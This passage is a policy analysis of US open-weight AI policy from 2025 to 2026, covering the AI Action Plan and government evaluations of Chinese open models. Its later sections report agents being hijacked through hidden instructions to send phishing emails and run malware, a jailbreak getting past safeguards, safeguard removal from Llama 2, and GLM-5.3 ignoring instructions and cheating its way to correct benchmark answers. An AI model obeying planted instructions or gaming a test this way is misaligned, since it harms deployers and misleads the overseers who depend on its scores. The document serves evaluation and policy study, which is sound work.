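On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order along with a long list of other executive actions. The repeal is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan.

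The end of Biden's order did not cancel the diffusion rule, because BIS had based the rule on a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act. A February briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), noted that the rule appeared to have support in both parties and that Biden's officials reported having consulted the incoming team. The firm could not tell what Trump would do with the rule. In the meantime, the government had a licence threshold but no longer had a reporting requirement to show which companies were reaching it.

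DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. The licence allowed commercial use, and DeepSeek reported that the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI had shown a first version of o1 four months earlier and kept its weights private. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost under $6 million. That figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of the chips, but many readers took it as the cost of the whole project. On 27 January, Nvidia, the American chipmaker, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

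Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and saw some good in cheaper methods. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for Commerce secretary, complained at his Senate hearing two days later that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and on Nvidia chips obtained by evading export controls, and he wanted this to stop. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Lawmakers and agencies soon began trying to ban DeepSeek's products.

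Companies interpreted the episode according to their own interests. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness, and in March OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which already published its weights, told investors that one open standard would spread around the world and that it ought to be American. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, argued that R1 made controls on chip exports more important. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs.

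R1 weakened the argument for the exemption more than it weakened the rule's legal mechanism. BIS had relied on closed labs' secret methods to keep them ahead, but their lead now looked short. The weight control could not have applied to R1, because DeepSeek had published it and because by outside estimates V3's training had used around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 also showed that operations could be a poor guide to capability, since a lab using far less computing power had come close to a leading closed model on several tests.

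R1's own effect on policy is harder to judge. Trump had cancelled Biden's order before anyone in Washington had reacted to the model. But R1 made openness part of the contest with China, which it had not been in the diffusion rule. Lutnick and Zuckerberg both started from the fact that foreign developers build on American open models, which Lutnick saw as a leak and Zuckerberg as a source of American influence. NTIA had described both possibilities six months earlier.

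### The rule is withdrawn

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS had told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned a formal notice, with a replacement to follow. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither reason had much to do with open weights, which the rule had left unrestricted. The larger complaint was about chips, since the rule would have limited how many most countries could buy.

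The replacement was slow to come. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft, mainly about chips, that would have required permits for exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). On 7 August 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed the exception for closed weights under code 4E091 in *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, more than a year after the department had stopped enforcing it.

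The withdrawal changed almost nothing for companies that wanted to publish their weights, because the general exclusion for published technology was older than the diffusion rule and stayed in force. The withdrawal did remove the only federal rule that would have required officials to keep deciding which open model was the best in the world.

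## The AI Action Plan of July 2025: promoting American open models

The White House was already writing its own AI policy when the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025. On 23 July, President Trump's advisers published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which he had ordered in January. About one of its 28 pages concerns open models. A year after NTIA had asked whether publishing weights was too dangerous, Trump's advisers were asking how to make American open models the ones that everybody uses.

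### What the companies asked for

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) began by inviting comments through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared on 6 February with a deadline of 15 March and a limit of 15 pages per reply. It covered about twenty topics, including "open source development" and, separately, "risks". NTIA had asked the public dozens of questions about model weights alone, whereas OSTP in effect asked one broad question about which policies would sustain American dominance in AI.

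The government received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), and many supported open models. IBM argued that more people examining a model would find more of its flaws, and it wanted the government to supply smaller organisations with computing power and data. MIT's computer science laboratory supported a mix of open and closed licensing and doubted that either would keep software from determined, well-resourced adversaries. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, put open innovation first among its four priorities. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, wanted the government to prioritise open models in its own work.

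Meta, which had the most to lose from restrictions, spent most of its submission on open models. The Platformer newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's central argument that export controls on such models would take the United States out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for everyone else. The column also points out that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention. NTIA's geopolitical argument had covered both points.

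OpenAI's submission (2025) is more complicated, because the company then sold closed models and was about to announce an open one. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed "a false choice" and wanted both, so that other countries would build on American technology. It argued that controls on weights, "if any", should leave room for American models to spread faster than Chinese ones. It was much harder on DeepSeek, which it described as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, which is a risk for anyone who uses the weights. It also said that DeepSeek must hand over user data when the Chinese authorities ask, which applies to people who use DeepSeek's app or servers but not to those who run the downloaded weights themselves.

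OpenAI wanted federal officials to test foreign models for back doors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It also suggested that data centres in allied countries might have to ban Chinese chips, along with models that violate privacy or create security risks. The White House adopted the testing proposal but not the ban.

Anthropic (2025) asked for the most government involvement. It wanted "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", though it did not say whether these should apply to published weights, and most of its discussion of weights was about theft. It also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether American or foreign. As an example it gave R1, which it had found answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. But it also judged that R1 had no abilities that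 directly threatened national security. By NTIA's standard this was weak evidence of marginal risk. It better supported Anthropic's request for testing, because somebody in government would need to notice when a freely available model answered such questions well.

Platformer complained that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. That is fair, and Anthropic did much the same. The companies' reactions to R1 are therefore little evidence of which position was right, but they help explain why the plan's drafters could support open models and worry about China at the same time.

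### Sacks, Krishnan and Ball

Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios of OSTP; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-hosts *All-In*, the podcast that helped host the Washington summit where Trump launched the plan. He had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models six months before he signed the plan, which encouraged American companies' foreign rivals to build on American weights.

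Dean Ball was the main drafter on the staff, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. He had joined OSTP that spring from a research post and left soon after the plan's launch. He had earlier opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, partly because he expected it to discourage companies from releasing open ones.

Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had lobbied against limits on open models, until Trump named him senior policy adviser on AI in December 2024. He worked closely with Sacks, but no public account shows which lines of the plan Krishnan contributed.

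Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open models as unexpected, because some members of the administration thought China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Howard Lutnick had made that complaint in January, before he became Commerce secretary.

### The open-model section, line by line

The plan's section on open models, "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI", opens by describing both kinds as models that developers make freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, without distinguishing between the two.

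This matters for the three benefits that follow:

- Start-ups can use open models flexibly without depending on the supplier of a closed one.
- Businesses and governments can adopt AI for sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
- Academics need access to a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.

Published weights are enough for the first two, but the third also needs the training data, which is not released with the best-known open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek's. The academic argument is therefore a reason to favour fully open models over open-weight ones. The plan does not make that distinction, but the National Science Foundation soon did when it chose what to fund.

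The next sentence sets the goal that America should have "leading open models founded on American values". The plan does not define these values, but the preceding section gives some idea of what they are. It calls for models that protect free speech and pursue objective truth, and for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. It also orders tests of Chinese models for censorship, so "American" here partly means "not shaped by the Chinese Communist Party".

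A developer can train a model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square frankly, but once the weights are public, anyone can retrain it to do otherwise. American values would survive mainly in unmodified copies, which may be most of them, since many users run a model as released.

The plan also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they "could" become global standards in "some" areas of business and in academic research. As with other software, once engineers in Jakarta or Nairobi have built tools, staff training and products around one family of models, switching costs money, which favors later versions from the same developer. American companies gain customers for related services, and American choices about how models work spread with the models. NTIA made a similar point in 2024. The plan does not estimate how much influence this would bring. That influence may be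 limited, because users of free weights owe the developer nothing, can run the models on Chinese chips, and can change to a better model when one appears.

On open models, the plan comes closest to a rule where it says that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", though the government should create a supportive environment for open ones. Companies could read this as a promise that the administration would neither ban open weights nor require them. But the plan was a policy paper, and it gave companies no legal right that later officials would have to respect.

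Five recommended actions follow.

1. *A market for computing power.* A company that wants large-scale computing often has to sign a long contract with one of the big cloud providers, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The drafters wanted something like the markets for commodities such as oil. In a spot market, a buyer pays today's price for immediate use. In a forward market, a buyer fixes a price now for use later. A university team that needed 500 chips for three weeks in March could then buy only those weeks. An hour of computing is less uniform than a barrel of oil, however, because chips, networks and locations differ, and cheaper computing would help closed labs too.
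2. *More resources from companies.* Agencies were to work with technology firms to give researchers more computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which had started in January 2024.
3. *A permanent operation for NAIRR.* The government would build a "lean and sustainable" capability to run it after the pilot.
4. *A research plan.* OSTP would write a new national strategy for federal AI research.
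5. *Adoption by smaller firms.* NTIA would bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models.

Only the fifth of the five recommendations mentions open models. The other four would help anyone short of computing power, on the reasonable assumption that such people are more likely to publish what they make. None would pay or otherwise reward companies for releasing weights.

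FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) reported another gap in the plan. The plan argued that open models suit governments with sensitive data, but it did not tell federal agencies to use them, although the AI Alliance had asked for this. Mark Surman, president of the software foundation Mozilla, had suggested in 2023 that federal purchasing could provide the market that open-source technology lacked. Whitney McNamara of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies defended the omission to FedScoop, saying that proprietary software is often the better choice and that the plan was the wrong place to be prescriptive.

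### Chinese models and American exports

The plan's section on free speech called for CAISI to study frontier models from China for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish results "as appropriate". Under a separate part of the plan, CAISI was to look for security weaknesses and back doors in the AI systems of rival countries. The intelligence agencies, CAISI and others were also to collect information on foreign frontier projects. CAISI began publishing its assessments in September 2025.

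These instructions supported the case for American open models. If a Kenyan bank is choosing between two free models, an American finding that one censors answers or is easier to hijack gives the bank a reason to choose the other. Because such findings can help promote American models, officials have an interest in the result. CAISI's tests can still be sound, but readers have reason to check the methods, particularly where the American models in the comparison are closed and the bank could not download them.

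The export policy aimed to sell American AI abroad. According to McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a law firm's summary, the administration wanted allies and partners to receive American hardware, models, software and standards. On the day of the plan's launch, Trump signed an order directing the Commerce Department to set up an export programme. Groups of companies would propose complete packages, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications, and federal agencies could help with loans and diplomacy. The department began consulting industry on the details that October.

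Open weights fit this programme awkwardly. Washington chooses which countries receive the packages, but a published model is available everywhere, including China. The packages also bundle models with American chips, whereas somebody who downloads Llama can run it on whatever hardware they have. Open models may still help exporters by making American tools familiar.

A second order signed that day gave the White House budget office 120 days to issue guidance on federal purchases of language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership*. The order favoured neither open nor closed models, and it told the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose their weights.

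### The plan beside the 2024 report

| | NTIA report, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does publishing weights add more risk than benefit, and what should the government do? | How can America have the leading open models? |
| Evidence | 332 comments, published research and a three-part test of marginal risk | Three stated benefits and a prediction about global standards, with no studies cited |
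| Risks of American open models | A chapter's worth, from weapons to sexual images | Not discussed in the open-model section |
| Monitoring | Indicators, thresholds and prepared responses for each risk | Tests of frontier models and of Chinese models, with no programme for open weights |
| Grounds for restricting later | Risks that substantially outweigh benefits | None given |
| Who decides on release | The developer, for now | The developer |
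| Public computing for researchers | In favour | In favour |

The Biden and Trump administrations had similar immediate policies on open-weight models. Neither stopped companies from publishing weights. Both wanted researchers to have more computing power, thought start-ups benefited from free models, and saw some advantage in foreigners using American ones. The rules for releasing a model were the same in August 2025 as a year earlier.

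NTIA had left open whether to restrict open models and proposed gathering more evidence that could change the policy. The AI Action Plan treats the benefits of open models as settled and sets out to promote them. Its open-model section gives officials no guidance on what to do if they find that an American open model is dangerous.

The White House now asked NTIA, which had earlier proposed monitoring open models, to help businesses adopt them. Washington Technology overstated the agency's earlier support for open models, writing that its 2024 report had told President Biden that developers should publish the weights of general-purpose models. NTIA had only advised against stopping them from doing so.

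The plan still provides for monitoring. Its introduction promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", and a later part has CAISI evaluate frontier models for national-security risks together with their developers. The text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also provides for meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, federal test facilities and research into how models work internally. These measures apply to models in general. NTIA had argued that closed models usually show dangerous abilities first, so testing frontier models can partly serve to monitor open ones, provided that someone then estimates how long open models will take to gain the same abilities. The plan did not assign anyone to make that estimate.

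The Action Plan's biosecurity section is closer to NTIA's thinking. Under the plan, laboratories with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Most of NTIA's sample grid consisted of similar controls on materials.

In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the plan, including its emphasis on safety testing, and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. But it still wanted strict export controls and standards that would make developers disclose more. The plan's chapters on export controls covered computing power and chipmaking equipment but not model weights, which the diffusion rule had controlled for closed models.

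### What agencies did next

The clearest result came three weeks later, on 14 August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years for the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. The foundation put in $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. Ai2 publishes its training data and code along with the weights, so the money went to the fully open models that the plan's argument about academic research depends on.

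The plan probably did not cause this award, although the foundation presented it as support for the plan. The award came from an existing programme for research infrastructure, whose reviews take far longer than the three weeks between the plan and the award. The plan did make it easy for federal agencies to announce support for open models.

Public computing moved more slowly. The foundation invited bids to run a NAIRR operations centre, with up to $35 million over about five years, which fits the word "lean". The earlier proposal for a full NAIRR, which NTIA had cited, was for $2.6 billion over six years, more than seventy times as much. The two sums are not directly comparable, since the centre would coordinate computing that companies and other agencies provide, but a researcher who needs thousands of chips for months is unlikely to get them this way.

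The plan's effort to increase adoption has produced the fewest visible results. The instruction to NTIA came with no budget, target or deadline, and there is little public sign that it changed what small firms use. Federal agencies did get easier access to one family of open-weight models, though this was not part of the plan. In September 2025, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, added Llama to the AI tools it had checked for federal use. The agency had no price to negotiate because the weights were free.

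In August 2026, the White House left open models off the list of critical and emerging technologies in its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). The list, in an appendix, covers 14 areas, and agencies are to give these technologies a dedicated place in their research. Its 12 subfields under AI and autonomy include foundation models, robotics, interpretability and AI security. Stan (2026), in *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, counted 15 areas and reported that the document mentions digital assets and brain-computer interfaces but neither open weights nor open-source development.

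The omission of open weights matters less than it appears to. The previous list, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), did not mention them either, so the new list did not drop them. Both lists name technologies, and publishing weights is a way of distributing one. Closed models are not listed either. An open language model counts as a foundation model, so it is eligible for whatever support the list brings. The White House also called the list's subfields illustrative and promised a more detailed plan for each technology, so the plan for AI will be a better test of its position on open models. Still, a year after officials had claimed geostrategic value for open models, they wrote a 24-page strategy on technology and national security that did not use the idea.

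### Did the government pay for what it promoted?

Critics can make a strong case that the government encouraged open models without funding them. The five actions specify no funding amounts. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research in the U.S.*, by a co-author of Ai2's submission, described the plan's comments on open models and research investment as limited. The Ai2 award comes to about $30 million a year from both funders, and only half of that is public money. Training a leading system costs far more, so Ai2 can do valuable science with the award but should not be expected to produce the "leading" open model that the plan called for.

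For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration also proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which runs NAIRR and funded Ai2, by more than half. Congress instead kept the agency's budget close to the previous level. For 2027, The Cipher Brief reported, the president proposed raising defence spending to nearly $1.5 trillion and cutting federal research and development.

The plan could not spend money that Congress had not approved, and most of its 90 or so recommendations have no dollar figure attached. Some support also requires no money. A credible promise to leave release decisions to developers helps companies that fear Washington will make them withdraw a model or apply for a licence, and Meta had asked for little else. Private companies could provide funding, as Nvidia did for half of Ai2's project. OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights without a subsidy two weeks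 after the plan's launch, but it had announced them in March, so little of this can be credited to the plan.

This was not enough to meet the plan's own goal. By 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, as Hedlin noted. Federal money might not have changed this, since Meta could outspend any programme under discussion and Llama still lost its place at the front. But a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model and then gives it away must earn the money back somewhere else, and advice from NTIA does not help with that.

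Companies' attitudes had also changed by then. The industry letter of summer 2026, which Microsoft (2026) published, still defended open models a year after the White House had promised to encourage them. It did so partly by warning that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The August 2026 strategy could justify more federal support for open models. In it, the White House told agencies to avoid competing with private investment and to carry more of the cost where security needs are critical and companies have little incentive to pay. A leading American open model would meet both conditions if officials believe that it has geostrategic value and that no company can profit from giving it away. Hedlin's advance market commitment would be one way to provide that support.

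## Government tests of open models since September 2025

CAISI issued its first evaluation of Chinese models under the Action Plan on 30 September 2025 and evaluated at least five more Chinese open-weight models over the next year. British testers examined several of the same models. These tests are the closest any government has come to producing the evidence that NTIA found missing in 2024. In most areas they give little reason to restrict open weights, but whether the hacking risk justifies restrictions is less clear than it used to be.

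### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss had open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. Keeping a benchmark private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

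The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on one American model, which performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35 per cent less on average.

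The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a wording designed to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

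The hijacking result is more useful to someone choosing a model, because the harm falls on whoever deploys the model. The jailbreak result sounds more alarming but matters less for the debate over open weights, because people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards, as researchers did to Llama 2 for less than $200.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found that the results varied by language. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

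### Security findings and sales talk

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The CAISI press release listed adoption, along with security, as an area where DeepSeek trailed, although a model's popularity does not show whether it is safe. The press release also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

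The department tested a foreign competitor's models and promoted American ones in the same document, which gives buyers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia a reason to discount even the hijacking results.

The choice of comparison models is a more serious problem. For somebody who wants to run a model on their own machines, the relevant American one was gpt-oss, and the scores that CAISI published in December 2025 make the comparison possible. They show the percentage of tasks each model solved:

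| Benchmark | gpt-oss (US, open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | GPT-5 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |

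V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's full list, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. American closed models dominated, but among models that anyone could download, the Chinese ones were already ahead in areas other than hacking. However, a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 per cent of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same age.

In CAISI's defence, the Action Plan had assigned it to study foreign models' adoption and political influence, so it did not choose those subjects itself. Its later work is a better answer to the critics. For its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing any scores. For the cost comparison, it excluded American models that performed much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per unit of text, a stated rule that left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4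 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Publishing this result is evidence that CAISI does not exist to sell American models.

### How far behind the open models are

The V4 Pro evaluation also put a number on the open-closed gap. CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring, where a statistician estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the students are AI models. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

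pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas, and put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

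DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. Its estimate differed from CAISI's largely because the two used different tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro appeared to match the leading models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

A single ability score also relies on the assumption that a model ahead on one kind of task is ahead on the others, which does not fit V4 Pro well. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems but trailed it by 14 points on hacking puzzles. Any estimate that open models are "eight months behind" is therefore an average over subjects, and officials worried about hacking need a separate figure for it.

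In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how many months open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave open and closed models the same tasks, matched each open model with the closed model that had about the same success rate, and counted the months between their releases.

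The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical job but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), performed as well at every level of difficulty as closed models released four months earlier.

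The testers also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step without help. One has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The commonly cited gap of four to seven months combines these two results. The table lists them beside CAISI's figures, including those from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

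| Open model | Tester and measure | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
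| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. The newer estimate is still rough because it depends on the release dates of a few closed models. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a month later, the estimate would have changed by a month. The institute treated the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it had few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may just be poor at long plans. It did little to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances.

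Other estimates are close to these. Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had suggested five to seven months in June 2026, according to Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026). 4o4-ai reported that a study rating hacking tasks by how long they take human experts put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. For AI in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had given four to eight months, using outside data. Because these estimates come from such different methods, their agreement makes a true lag of two years very unlikely.

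### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The lag shows when open models reach a given level but not how dangerous that level is. The most informative test of that danger is ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a flawed version of the software and the official fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches on the way to full control of the target.

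In the July 2026 assessment, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 per cent, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Mythos Preview. A week after NIST (2026) published that result, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot's new model 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, whereas the best closed models averaged 20. But it did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before.

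The two institutes issued these findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for posting the weights. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The company's notes on the model, *GLM-5.3*, report that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and more than doubled on some tests of building attacks. Z.ai achieved this in about two months by further training the base model that underlies GLM-5.2. A single test of a published model can become outdated because outsiders can also train it further, although few have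 Z.ai's resources.

In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found in a 30 October evaluation that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

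Estimates differ on how close this brings open models to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that models comparable to it "have now arrived". In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch's figure deserves more weight on this point because Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones.

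### What these tests can miss

CAISI tested the open models as their developers had published them. It did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed, so it described its misuse results for that model as a lower bound. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

When CAISI measured ability, it switched off the companies' outer filters on the American closed models to see the most that they could do, and it switched the filters back on to measure safeguards. Both choices make sense, but the published lag of open models is measured against unfiltered closed models that ordinary customers cannot use. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that does, so for criminal use the open models may not be behind at all.

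Back doors are harder to test for. A tester would have to find by chance the input that triggers one, and without the training data there is no obvious place to look. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took up this concern in November. CAISI's hijacking tests measure whether a model obeys a stranger's instructions, so they do not address back doors. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's weights and ran them on its own machines instead of using the company's online service, so the results cannot show what Z.ai does with customers' data.

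High scores can also hide bad conduct, because a benchmark that checks only the final answer counts successful cheating as skill. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that some of its successes came from cheating.

The cyber ranges probably make every model look more dangerous than it is, because nobody is defending the network and setting off alarms has no consequences. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems once somebody had given it access, though many companies are small and weakly defended.

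### The marginal-risk test in 2026

Much of what CAISI found falls far short of NTIA's test, under which a danger must exceed what closed models and older tools allow and, to justify a restriction, what already published weights allow. High scores in mathematics or programming are not dangerous in themselves. Chinese closed services are politically slanted too, and a warning label or purchasing rule deals with slant better than a limit on publication. Susceptibility to hijacking mostly harms the people who choose the model, and they can choose another. GLM-5.2 also appeared to resist hijacking better than other open models. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded, although it gave way sooner than the American closed models when an automated system kept inventing new attacks.

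GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, and wrong answers would not help a user. The published tests do not show whether the model gave a novice more useful help than a search engine, which NTIA would have wanted to know. The 2024 advice to keep watching still fits, though somebody should have tested this by now.

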